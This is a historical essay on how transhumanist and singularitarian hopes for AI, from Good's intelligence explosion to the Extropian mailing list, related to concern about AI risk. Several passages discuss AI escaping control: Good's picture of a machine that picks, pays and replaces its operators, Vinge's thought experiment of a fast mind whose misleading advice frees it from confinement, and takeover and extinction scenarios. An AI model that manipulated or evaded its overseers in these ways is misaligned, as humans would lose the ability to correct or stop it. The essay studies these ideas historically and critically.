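# Transhumanist and Singularitarian Hope for AI and Its Changing Relation to Concern About AI Risk

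## The communities and the question their history raises

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. From the late 1980s, a loose circle of its supporters, who soon found one another through an email list, came to expect artificial intelligence to achieve much of this. On 9 January 2026, four veterans of that list debated AI online. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a treaty against building superhuman AI, with the US and China ready to bomb data centres in any country that defied it, while others on the panel stressed the danger of not building it. Max More's reason was that everyone alive is dying of ageing and AI could help. Vita-More's invitation to the event, *AI and Human Change* (2025), described the four as longtime friends.

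Yudkowsky had once been an evangelist for superhuman AI himself. These people read the same messages for years and wanted much the same things from technology, but they ended up far apart on whether anyone should build the AI they had all been waiting for. Critics of transhumanism often voice the suspicion that people who hope for a great deal from AI become complacent about its dangers, and this group is a useful test of it.

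### What the words mean

Julian Huxley, a British biologist, used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but the present movement took the word's meaning from More, a philosophy student who had moved from Britain to California and published a definition in 1990. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (More, 2013) also quotes a later definition, from a FAQ that many transhumanists wrote together. According to that definition, transhumanism is the view that technology can fundamentally improve the human condition, above all by ending ageing and enlarging people's mental and physical capacities, and that this is desirable. Neither claim is a forecast, and More adds that transhumanism entails no belief in inevitable progress or in a future free of danger.

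Extropianism is More's own version of transhumanism, optimistic and (at least at the start) largely libertarian. The name comes from "extropy", coined as the opposite of entropy. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Extropians wanted to increase it. They sought an indefinite lifespan and the removal of political, cultural and biological limits, and they distrusted any central authority that claimed to know how society should run.

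Life extension is the effort to slow, stop or reverse ageing, or to preserve people until somebody can. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people when they die, in the hope that later medicine will repair both the damage from freezing and whatever killed them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped to organise the transhumanist movement, records in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that Robert Ettinger launched the idea in the 1960s and that few people signed up. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw. Anyone who signs up is betting that civilisation will survive and keep advancing.

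Three terms concern AI directly. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. The singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes later events unpredictable to us. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge described it as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Writers have also used the word more loosely, and Bostrom notes that it often means the prediction that self-improving AI will bring radical change within a very short time. Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles* equates it with the arrival of AGI and the transformation that follows. The book describes that transformation as "likely to be profoundly bad" if people pay no attention, so one can believe in a singularity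 without looking forward to it.

LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, a reference entry on an online forum about rationality and AI, credits the word "singularitarian" to Mark Plus. In its earlier sense, the word meant anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, made action part of the definition, so that a singularitarian was someone who thought creating greater-than-human intelligence was desirable and worked to that end. From the start, this definition did not require expecting humans to survive. It excluded people who wanted a private singularity that left everybody else behind, but included people who expected the singularity to exterminate humanity and "go on to better things", so long as they expected it to exterminate them too.

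The last term is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) points out that under Bostrom's influential 2002 analysis, humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe if something permanently stopped it from becoming posthuman, or passing beyond its present biological limits. Farman finds this paradoxical. It is less paradoxical from inside the movement, because someone who thinks the posthuman future would be enormously good will count missing it as an enormous loss. The same hope that makes AI attractive therefore raises the stakes of getting it wrong.

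### One crowd with several causes

In the 1970s and 1980s, people interested in cryonics, space colonies, life extension and futurism mostly kept to separate clubs. Bostrom's history credits the Extropians with bringing them together. More and Tom W. Bell started *Extropy* magazine in 1988, and the Extropy Institute followed, with an email list from 1991 and conferences from 1994. Farman puts more weight on cryonics, which he calls transhumanism's "catchment site" because it drew in physicists, science fiction writers, space enthusiasts and, crucially, computer scientists. The two accounts are largely compatible, since cryonics supplied many of the people and a practical reason to care about the far future, while the Extropians gave them somewhere to talk.

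Some of the same people were involved in several of these communities. After leading the Extropy Institute, More ran Alcor, the main cryonics company in the United States. The futurist FM-2030, whose classes and circle in California contributed to the early movement, was cryopreserved at Alcor in 2000. The Observer (1995), in a cover story on the Extropians, listed Mark Plus, who coined "singularitarian", among the notable ones. Yudkowsky, whose Singularity Institute dates from 2000, wrote that singularitarianism drew its intellectual heritage from transhumanism and Extropianism, including their dislike of authority.

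The mailing list is the best evidence of contact. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which announces a searchable archive, reports that the original list carried about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Including the successor list, the archive holds 256,000 messages spanning twenty years. Notable members include Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Membership did not imply agreement, though. Bostrom remembers the list as a hangout for some people who liked futuristic ideas but "were not necessarily joiners", and he describes Hanson as a thoughtful regular in the milieu rather than a committed Extropian. In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to include people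 of all political views, and it had about 3,000 members by 2005.

Money also moved between these communities, although the public record of it is thinner. Farman reports that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, has funded biotechnology projects aimed at defeating death and work towards brain mapping and mind uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. A donor with that outlook could see longer lives and machine minds as parts of one programme.

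This overlap makes it harder to learn from the history. If twenty members of one list came to the same view of AI, they don't count as twenty independent observations, because they may have picked it up from each other. Extropians also tended to share a libertarian politics that could by itself produce both enthusiasm for technology and hostility to regulating it. Their politics is therefore a possible confound, a third factor that produces or hides a link between two other things, and it could explain much of any link between hope and lack of caution among them.

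### Two versions of the charge

People are complacent about a danger if they think it less likely than their own evidence suggests, or if they do less about it than that evidence warrants. Those who accuse others of complacency seldom say which they mean.

The probability version holds that hope makes people think disaster is less likely. Because they want the good outcome, they interpret the evidence favourably and arrive at, for example, 2 per cent where a disinterested reader would say 20. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, a critical study, makes a strong form of this claim, in which being a transhumanist already commits someone to expecting a net benefit. It argues that More underplays transhumanists' faith in that benefit, and that an investigation that found the dangers greater than the benefits "would seem to contravene the transhumanist ideology".

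More himself comes close to conceding the point. He wrote in 2013 that an optimistic flavour "necessarily permeates transhumanism", because nobody can believe that radical transformation is possible and desirable while also believing that we are doomed. But this argument rules out only a belief in certain doom. A person can think a transformation possible and want it badly while giving it a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone. Also, if transhumanists who turn pessimistic stop using the name, those who remain will look hopeful and unworried whether or not hope affects judgement.

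The probability version is informative only if "hope" means how good a person thinks the good outcome would be, not how likely they think it is. If hope meant expecting things to go well, hopeful people would by definition assign disaster a lower probability, and no history could confirm or refute the claim. The interesting claim is that valuing a good outcome distorts a person's estimate of how likely it is.

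According to the effort version, hope leads people to do less to prevent disaster, whatever probability they give it. Someone may sincerely put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent, yet spend every working day making AI more capable and none making it safe.

In his 1998 Extropian principles, More contrasted "practical optimism" with passive faith, which he said "breeds passivity" because it treats progress as a gift from a higher power. Practical optimists were supposed to work for progress while avoiding both complacency and recklessness. This is a fair reply to the charge that hope makes people idle, but it doesn't fully address where their effort goes, since a person can work very hard towards the benefits and hardly at all against the dangers. More also told Extropians to acknowledge problems without letting them dominate their thinking, which could be balance or neglect depending on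 how big the problems are.

### Accepting a risk is something else

Neither version covers someone who estimates a danger fairly and goes ahead because the benefit seems worth the risk, as patients do when they agree to dangerous surgery.

Let p be the probability that building superintelligence ends in disaster, G the gain if it goes well, and L the loss if it goes badly, both measured against not building it. The expected value of building is then (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive whenever p is below G/(G + L). If the gain and the loss are equally large, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the gain is four times the loss, it is 80 per cent. So a person who puts p at 30 per cent and still wants to build may be judging the danger correctly. There may be good reason to object that they have the wrong values for G and L, or that they have no right to gamble with other people's lives, but these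 objections are different from a charge of complacency.

The same formula also limits what accepting a risk can excuse. It can be rewritten as G − p(G + L), so reducing p by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of G + L. The more someone hopes for, the larger G is, and the more they should value making disaster less likely. Suppose a year of testing would reduce p from 30 per cent to 20 while giving up less than a tenth of G + L. Somebody who skips that year is complacent about effort, even though the decision to build passes the test. The calculation also does not correct for hope that has already lowered someone's estimate of p.

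Yudkowsky's principles of 2000 show how hard it can be to tell accepted risk from underestimated risk. He thought humanity's best chance of survival was to create the singularity as fast as possible, because someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also argued that delay would condemn people then alive to die of old age, and mentioned that all four of his grandparents were still living. Even if everyone knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, he wrote, creating one might still be a goal that all of humanity could share. This is an extreme form of accepted risk. Yet he also wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligent being would be super-ethical, and that he still thought this "probably true". If he believed this partly because he wanted it to be true, he also underestimated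 some of the risk he accepted.

### Three records

Three questions apply to writers in every period from 1965 to 2026: what good did they expect from AI, what harm did they think possible and how likely, and what did they ask people to do? A writer's answer to one does not determine their answers to the others, and most mistakes about this history come from inferring one answer from another.

*The Singularitarian Principles* contains all three. Yudkowsky hoped for endless growth for every human being and an end to the deaths of 150,000 people a day. He feared superintelligences with no reason to be fond of us, under which "we get broken up into spare atoms", and he feared nanotechnology even more, because he believed it would inevitably lead to a short war across the whole planet. He wanted AI built quickly, before that war came. He opposed suppressing the development of any technology, even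 nanotechnology, though he favoured stopping dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons from spreading. He argued that bans would only hand the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against one technology would soon be extended to the others. His policy, read alone, would suggest that he saw no danger. Effort against disaster therefore has to include whatever a person sincerely thought would work, even if it looks mistaken now.

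When early transhumanists did not write about fears, it is harder to tell whether they had any. Max More recalled in 2013 that they tended to stress the positive because they were arguing against a general opinion that their ideas were not even plausible, so they may have left out worries they had. He also wrote that the more risk-focused transhumanists still supported strong but cautious progress, because they believed that trying to block it would only increase the risk. That position had changed a great deal by 2026, as Yudkowsky's treaty shows.

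The dates of these texts also need care, because their writers kept revising them. In the version of *The Extropian Principles* sent to the mailing list in 1996, the opening principle was "Boundless Expansion" and the aim was "an unlimited lifespan"; by 1998 More had changed these to "Perpetual Progress" and "an indefinite lifespan". Yudkowsky's principles are dated 1 January 2000, but the surviving text is a revision from April 2001. In it he mentions that the invention of "Friendly AI", his institute's name for AI whose goals are reliably good for people, had made his earlier confidence "a bit more complicated".

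## 1965 to 1993: rescue and extinction in the first writings on superintelligence

The ideas that Extropians and singularitarians argued about were older than their movements. I. J. Good, a British statistician, had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War and helped build some of the first electronic computers. In a report for IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he described machines that would design better machines, and thought this could lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". He thought the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so he wanted people to give them the aim of serving human beings.

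The fear wasn't new in 1959. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the LessWrong writer lukeprog's (2012) timeline of early arguments, quotes Turing, who in 1951 expected machines "to take control" at some stage, and the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 urged people to destroy every machine while they still could. Unlike Butler, Good wanted the machine built soon.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The best-known version of the argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would be better at it than the people who built it and could design a machine better than itself, which would be a better designer still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably"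 be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

Good had already described how to reach the first such machine in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden saw no sense in building a machine with a man's intelligence when there was an easier way to make people. In 1965 Good replied with a similar point about cost, that for perhaps double the money the same machine could be ultraintelligent.

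"Unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose each generation of machines improves on the last by half as much as the previous generation did. All the improvements together then never exceed twice the first one, however many generations follow, and there is no explosion. For a runaway, machines have to get better at design at least as fast as the remaining design problems get harder, and Good's definition doesn't guarantee that. He did consider that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case he looked to specially bred human geniuses for rapid progress, but he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. An editor's note at the end of the 1962 chapter was more doubtful, and suggested that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. (The editor's example was psychical research.)

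### Survival on one condition

Good opened the 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The documentary maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on AI, thinks Good meant rescue from the nuclear arms race, war and pollution. Good's 1962 chapter fits that reading. He expected medicine to make giant strides every month and the machines to give sensible political advice, which people might accept if the machines came in sufficiently impressive boxes. He also foresaw overpopulation once disease was gone and unemployment once there were cheap robots, and expected the machines to help with both. His guess for the date was 1978.

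Good ends the 1965 paragraph by adding that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that writers almost always leave this condition out. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* omits it, and so does the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, even though MIRI works on the dangers of AI. Leaving the condition out is therefore poor evidence that a writer doesn't care about the danger, but it makes Good look more confident than he was.

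This condition is odd because it makes control depend on advice from the machine that needs controlling. People would have to decide whether to trust that advice before they had control, and a machine that wanted its freedom could give them false instructions. By 1970, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good had rejected the idea that operators could simply cut the power. He thought the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, pick older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. Yet in 1982 he still did not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems of making a machine ethical.

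In 1998 the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, gave Good, then 82, an award and asked him for a biography. He wrote a playful one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat later got a copy from Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it Good quoted his sentence about the survival of man and said he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

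Good had mentioned extermination as a possibility 39 years earlier, so this change, which Barrat calls a U-turn, was only partly new. His opinion of rivalry between states had changed much more. In 1962 he wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he supposed that the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together, which he called a possible route to world government. By 1998 he expected the rivalry to make any attempt at control fail.

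The biographical note gives only the reason, but other people had worked out how it might operate. Lukeprog quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that a government could either restrict its machine's information, making its advice worse, or lift the restrictions and in effect surrender the country to it. Cade also argued that any major nation led by a superior machine would come to dominate the world, so sooner or later some nation would build one. Each country then has a reason to hurry, even if every government would prefer that nobody built one. The same pressure works against Good's proviso that the machine be docile, because a country that takes the time to check may lose the race.

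In 1965 Good urged people to build the machine early and left much of the problem of control to the machine itself, which somewhat supports the effort version of the complacency charge. He gave no probability of extermination in any of these passages, so there is no way to tell whether hope had lowered his estimate. Hope did not stop him from seeing the danger, and he later changed his mind publicly, in terms unflattering to himself and everyone else, though almost nobody heard them.

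### Drexler's confinement and Moravec's culture

Two books of the 1980s gave different answers to Good's problem. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) reports that Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences would arrive soon and that they threatened the human status quo, but argued that people could confine them, physically or by rules, and then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge described this as Good's machine "with a dose of caution". Drexler's plan improves on trusting the machine's own advice, because people inspect the answers before acting on them, but it requires the inspectors to recognise a harmful answer from something much cleverer than they are. Drexler also worried about people in power, and Vinge reports his remark that governments with advanced nanotechnology might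 decide that they no longer needed citizens.

In a passage from *Mind Children* (1988) that lukeprog quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", because machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition with them. He asked why anyone should rush towards such machines, and answered that "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". Sooner or later, he argued, there would be a deadly virus, an asteroid, an expanding sun, an invasion from the stars or a black hole. A bigger and more capable culture could deal with worse disasters, and the worst disasters are the rarest, so a culture that grew fast enough would have "a finite chance of surviving forever".

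The arithmetic supports that last claim, though it sounds impossible. If a culture faces a 1 per cent chance of destruction every century, its chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is about 1 in 23,000, and its chance of lasting forever is zero. If growth halves the risk each century, from 1 per cent to a half, then a quarter and so on, the risks add up to 2 per cent, and its chance of lasting forever is about 98 per cent.

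The argument is weaker as a case for rushing. Asteroids and dying suns threaten people over very long periods, so waiting another century for safer machines would add little risk from them. If machines raise the danger this century from 1 to 20 per cent, a steep fall afterwards doesn't undo that increase. To justify rushing, Moravec would have to show either that some hazard is close or that a competitor won't wait.

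Moravec's concern was also unusual in that he wrote about the survival of a culture, which could in principle continue after machines had displaced the people who began it. The book's title suggests that he saw the machines as offspring, and parents generally hope that their children will outlive them. Someone who thinks this way can expect humanity's replacement without counting it as a loss. But the passage is less cheerful than the title, because in it Moravec presents the machines as a threat and defends the rush as a necessity.

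Good had described a bleaker version of this idea in 1970. He imagined machines taking over, humans dying out and a complicated machine society carrying on with nobody conscious to enjoy it. He gave this "zombie world" a value of zero and ranked it above many past human societies, which he thought had negative value because most people lived in misery and a few in luxury. Someone who makes that comparison may estimate the chance of extinction accurately and still object to extinction less than others do.

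### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge first wrote about the singularity in print in January 1983, in an opinion piece for *Omni* magazine, according to his own list of publications, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He presented a fuller treatment ten years later, at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. He began by forecasting that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended".

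Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network might "wake up", people might become so closely joined to their computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In comments from 2003, included in a 2013 reprint, *Technological Singularity*, he still thought the range reasonable.

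Vinge first asked whether the Singularity could be avoided, and allowed that it might never happen. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons did far more work than people assumed, which could put the best machines ten orders of magnitude behind the brain. In that case, hardware progress might level off, leaving a golden age that was also an end of progress. In 2003 he added the objection he had come to consider the strongest, that people might build the hardware but never manage to organise it into a mind.

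Vinge was much firmer about whether the Singularity could be deliberately avoided, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that work would continue even if every government understood and deeply feared the threat, because each advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Five years later, Good gave nearly the same reason for expecting extinction. Yudkowsky would combine Vinge's forecast with Drexler's nanotechnology to argue for hurrying.

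Vinge's claim about bans is stronger than his argument for it. A competitive advantage gives people a reason to break a ban, but whether they do also depends on how easily others can detect a violation and how serious the consequences would be. Vinge didn't examine either factor, nor did he consider how much a delay might be worth even if a ban eventually failed.

Vinge thought that even if nobody could prevent the Singularity, people might still be able to guide it so that they survive. He rejected Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, ten years of thought inside the house take about five minutes outside, so the masters have almost no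 time to notice a plan. The prisoners in this example have only "weak superhumanity", a fast version of a human mind. Vinge expected strong superhumanity to differ from us more as we differ from dogs, and he doubted that a thousand years of fast dog thought would produce any human insight.

The thought experiment assumes that the machine wants to get out, and readers readily accept this because they imagine themselves as the prisoner. Good had seen in 1959 that much would depend on what the machines wanted. Vinge considered building rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into the machine's mind, but thought that rules strict enough to work would make it less able than an unrestricted rival. Competition would then favour the more dangerous version, so his objection to safe design, like his objection to bans, assumes that nobody can stop the race.

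Vinge warned that failure could make the post-human era "pretty bad". Humanity might become physically extinct, and that was perhaps not the most frightening possibility. Minds roughly equal to ours might survive as components of larger ones, some of them doing nothing but processing signals. Vinge described himself as a rampant technological optimist, yet he admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing these events from a distance of a thousand years instead of twenty.

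He still thought people could influence how it began, much as a small push can determine where an avalanche starts. In 2003 he commented that this influence would depend on the speed of the transition. A "soft takeoff", lasting decades or more, would leave time for planning and experiment. A "hard takeoff" would take a few hundred hours, and he thought the worst kind might come from an arms race between two states that surrendered human judgement in the final hours.

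### Amplifying people instead

Vinge favoured intelligence amplification, which means making people more intelligent by connecting them more closely to computers and to one another. He thought this would probably be much easier than AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. It would also let people take part in the change. He suggested that chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers, that programmers write software to help groups think together, and that researchers connect computers directly to nerves. But he did not want AI research to be ignored or to lose funding.

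Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was also safer. By the end of the paper, which also circulates as *The Singularity* (1993), he was no longer sure. One informal reviewer had told him that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one. In the end, he recommended only that people consider amplification, because it might give them more options.

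Even the best outcome troubled Vinge. In it, humans would become their own successors, anyone who preferred to remain unaltered would be treated kindly, and people could live as long as the universe. But a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after some thousands of years, and a mind that did grow might have little fellow-feeling left for the person it had once been. Life-extension advocates wanted this kind of immortality, but Vinge could not say whether the person who wanted it would still be there to enjoy it. He thought this future matched many of our happiest dreams from one angle and looked much like his worst case from another.

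### Four warnings without a programme

The four men had different hopes for superhuman machines but more similar fears. Good wanted machines to save civilisation from its own problems, Drexler wanted answers that people could safely use, Moravec wanted a culture that could outlast any disaster, and Vinge wanted humans to become the superhuman minds themselves. All four thought that superhuman machines could threaten humanity's position, and Good and Vinge wrote explicitly of extinction. None of them called for a halt, but they disagreed about what to do. Good recommended building early and attending to the machine's motives, Drexler recommended confining it, Moravec recommended continued growth, and Vinge recommended giving human-computer teams more attention.

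No one did sustained work on prevention in this period. Good (1970) came nearest to starting some in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, where he proposed an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, but that didn't happen on anything like his schedule. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describe most thought on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative and date more rigorous work to the following decade.

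Complacency may explain some of the delay, but there are at least two other possible reasons. Researchers had no machine remotely like the one Good described, so they had little to test a safeguard on. Vinge had also argued that nobody could prevent the singularity and that confinement would not work, and a reader who accepted both conclusions might do nothing out of fatalism. It can be hard to tell a fatalist from a complacent optimist, since neither is working on safeguards.

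## 1988 to 1999: what Extropians and life-extensionists hoped AI would do

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and Moravec's *Mind Children* contained warnings, but they became recommended reading for people eager for the future they described. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, included both among ten books that covered the basics of Extropian thought. The list also included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues that markets could replace the state. A newcomer who worked through the list would read about superhuman machines along with the case against government.

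### From fifty copies to a mailing list

Max More and Tom Bell, who called himself T. O. Morrow, produced fifty copies of the first issue of *Extropy* in August and September 1988, according to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000). Bostrom dates the Extropy Institute to 1992, a year after its email list began. The website opened in 1996, and the magazine, which had several thousand subscribers, moved to the web in 1997. Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* lists four conferences in the 1990s, in 1994, 1995, 1997 and 1999.

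For a time, the list was free to read for thirty days, after which readers had to pay an annual fee. Goertzel knew of no other email list that charged its members. He let his subscription lapse, but he was impressed that people who wanted markets everywhere had applied the idea to their own conversation.

### Optimism as a rule of conduct

More's five original principles were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Members remembered them by their initials, which spell "Best do it so". Spontaneous order, the libertarian principle among them, was the idea that free people produce a better order than a planner can, and More later replaced it with "open society".

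Boundless expansion meant that intelligence, lifespan and personal capacity should grow without fixed limit, and it gave Extropians no reason to stop at the human brain or at anything resembling a human. Under the FAQ's definition of a posthuman, a being is more "extropian" the more extreme its improvements are and the less it resembles the humans of history. Someone who accepts that definition can't object to superhuman machines simply because they would be unlike us. They would have to object that the machines might harm us or might lack whatever makes a life worth having.

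The texts mostly treat dynamic optimism, which More had renamed practical optimism by 1998, as a rule of conduct rather than a prediction that things will go well. The Institute's definition of extropy, which Goertzel quotes, calls this optimism an "attitude", to be put into practice through rational thinking and technology. People adopt an attitude because it helps them, whether or not it matches the odds. *Extropianism* (Munafo, 2025), a sympathiser's overview, similarly reads the principle as advice to find the best thing to do and do it. More attached his warnings about recklessness and passive faith to this principle.

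This rule is a problem because it works by changing what people expect. A founder who believes her company will succeed may work harder and improve its chances, but her bank should not use her estimate when it prices the loan. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster is in the same position as the bank. An Extropian would have needed two estimates, an encouraging one to work by and an unbiased one for judging danger, and the principles gave no method for keeping them separate.

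Extropians also had evidence for their optimism. Munafo presents the movement as a reply to the "doomsayers" of the 1960s and 1970s, such as Paul Ehrlich, who predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1980s. Munafo thinks these predictions failed because they left out technological progress. That is a fair criticism of predictions about food, where new technology relieves the shortage, but it is much weaker as reassurance about AI, where the new technology is the source of the danger and faster progress may bring it sooner. Munafo also credits regulation with part of the improvement in air pollution, which a libertarian movement was likely to overlook.

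### Why a frozen patient needs better machines

Extropians liked to joke that being frozen is the second-worst thing that can happen to you, and that the worst is dying without being frozen. According to Krieger and colleagues, many of them had arranged for cryonic suspension. Max More had been the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor. Extropians and cryonicists continued to overlap through the decade. Cryonics magazine (1999) announced a June 2000 conference on health and longevity, with Alcor as the main sponsor and Drexler and Vita-More among the speakers.

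In the 1990s, cryonicists filled the body with chemicals that limit ice damage and cooled it slowly to the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Microscopes showed that the tissue cracked, but mostly between cells, and the FAQ compared the broken surfaces to jigsaw pieces that still fitted together. Surgeons could not rejoin them, so cryonicists looked to Drexler's nanotechnology, in the form of robots small enough to enter a cell yet with the computing power of a mainframe.

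Somebody would have to design those robots and work out where each fragment belonged. A superintelligence was an obvious candidate, and Goertzel describes the young Yudkowsky's plan as building a computer smarter than people so that it could solve the other puzzles for them. Another route also required powerful computers, which might copy the pattern of connections in a brain and run the person as software. The FAQ predicted that such "uploads" would think hundreds or thousands of times faster than a biological brain. For people with these plans, progress in computing was partly a matter of their own medical treatment.

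Ralph Merkle, who worked on nanotechnology, used a table to argue for signing up for cryonics. In Merkle's table, you live only if you sign up and cryonics works, so signing up can't leave you worse off, apart from the fee. Munafo, who keeps a copy of the FAQ on his website, added a note comparing this to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is a good bet however unlikely God's existence may be.

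The word "works" in the table covers four conditions. The freezing has to preserve what matters, the company has to stay in business, civilisation has to survive and keep advancing, and somebody in the future has to want to revive the patients. If each has a 60 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four happen is about 13 per cent. A disaster with AI would reduce that chance to zero. The table also omits the outcome in which a patient wakes up in a world that he or she would rather not have seen.

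Cryonics ought to make people less hurried about AI, because if the freezing has worked, fifty more years of careful research would do a frozen patient almost no harm. Merkle also suggested, half seriously, that the proper clinical trial of cryonics would be to freeze a group of patients, wait 150 years and see how many could be revived. Only people who doubt that freezing works have a selfish reason to hurry, because a breakthrough ten years after their death would probably come too late for them. Most cryonicists had such doubts. The FAQ called the chance of repair "small but finite" and treated signing up as a precaution, while the real hope was still to live long enough not to need it.

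### Dates that suited the forecasters

That hope may have affected people's forecasts. In 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes gave a talk in Austria called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reproduces the recollection of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who was in the audience. Maes had listed everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would move their minds into computers. She plotted the date each person gave against the year that person would turn seventy, and the dates matched. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, another retelling, adds that the forecasters were all men, and that Maes suspected women felt less need for immortality in silicon because pregnancy was a more physical way of making a copy of oneself.

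If the match was as close as Brooks remembers, it is the best evidence from the period for the probability version of the complacency charge, because it shows that people's wishes biased their estimates. But the evidence is one man's memory of a plot in a talk, with no count of the forecasters it covered. Part of the match can also be explained without wishful thinking. Munafo notes that several ways of extrapolating progress put the singularity about thirty years away in both 1998 and 2014. A forty-year-old who predicts it in thirty years, for whatever reason, is predicting it for when he turns seventy. This would not produce a match among forecasters of very different ages, so one would need to know their ages to judge the explanation.

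Extropians could explain how they reached their forecast. Krieger and colleagues gave 2035 as the most common guess for the beginning of the singularity, and supported it with a calculation from 1998. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and each synapse can fire up to 1,000 times a second, which comes to 10^17 bits a second. An ordinary computer chip handled about 2 × 10^10. A company could buy a hundred computers for the cost of hiring one engineer, so the calculation compared the brain with 2 × 10^12 bits a second, a 50,000-fold difference. Computers doubled in performance for their price about every two years, so they needed nearly sixteen doublings, or about 32 years, to match the brain, which gives 2030.

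This arithmetic does not depend on the age of the person doing it. Its weak step is the inference from fast hardware to a working mind, which Vinge came to doubt. Some members were also wary of such curves. In *PREDICTION*, a post filed under December 1996, one of them went through an old article full of bold extrapolations, praised its author for not giving a date for a lunar colony ("Good move"), and recommended the article especially to people who liked to give dates.

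In 1995 seven Extropians estimated dates for advances such as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, introduced a retrospective on their estimates. Drexler's dates turned out worst. He expected that by 2026 there would be complete molecular assemblers, revived cryonics patients, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system, none of which exist.

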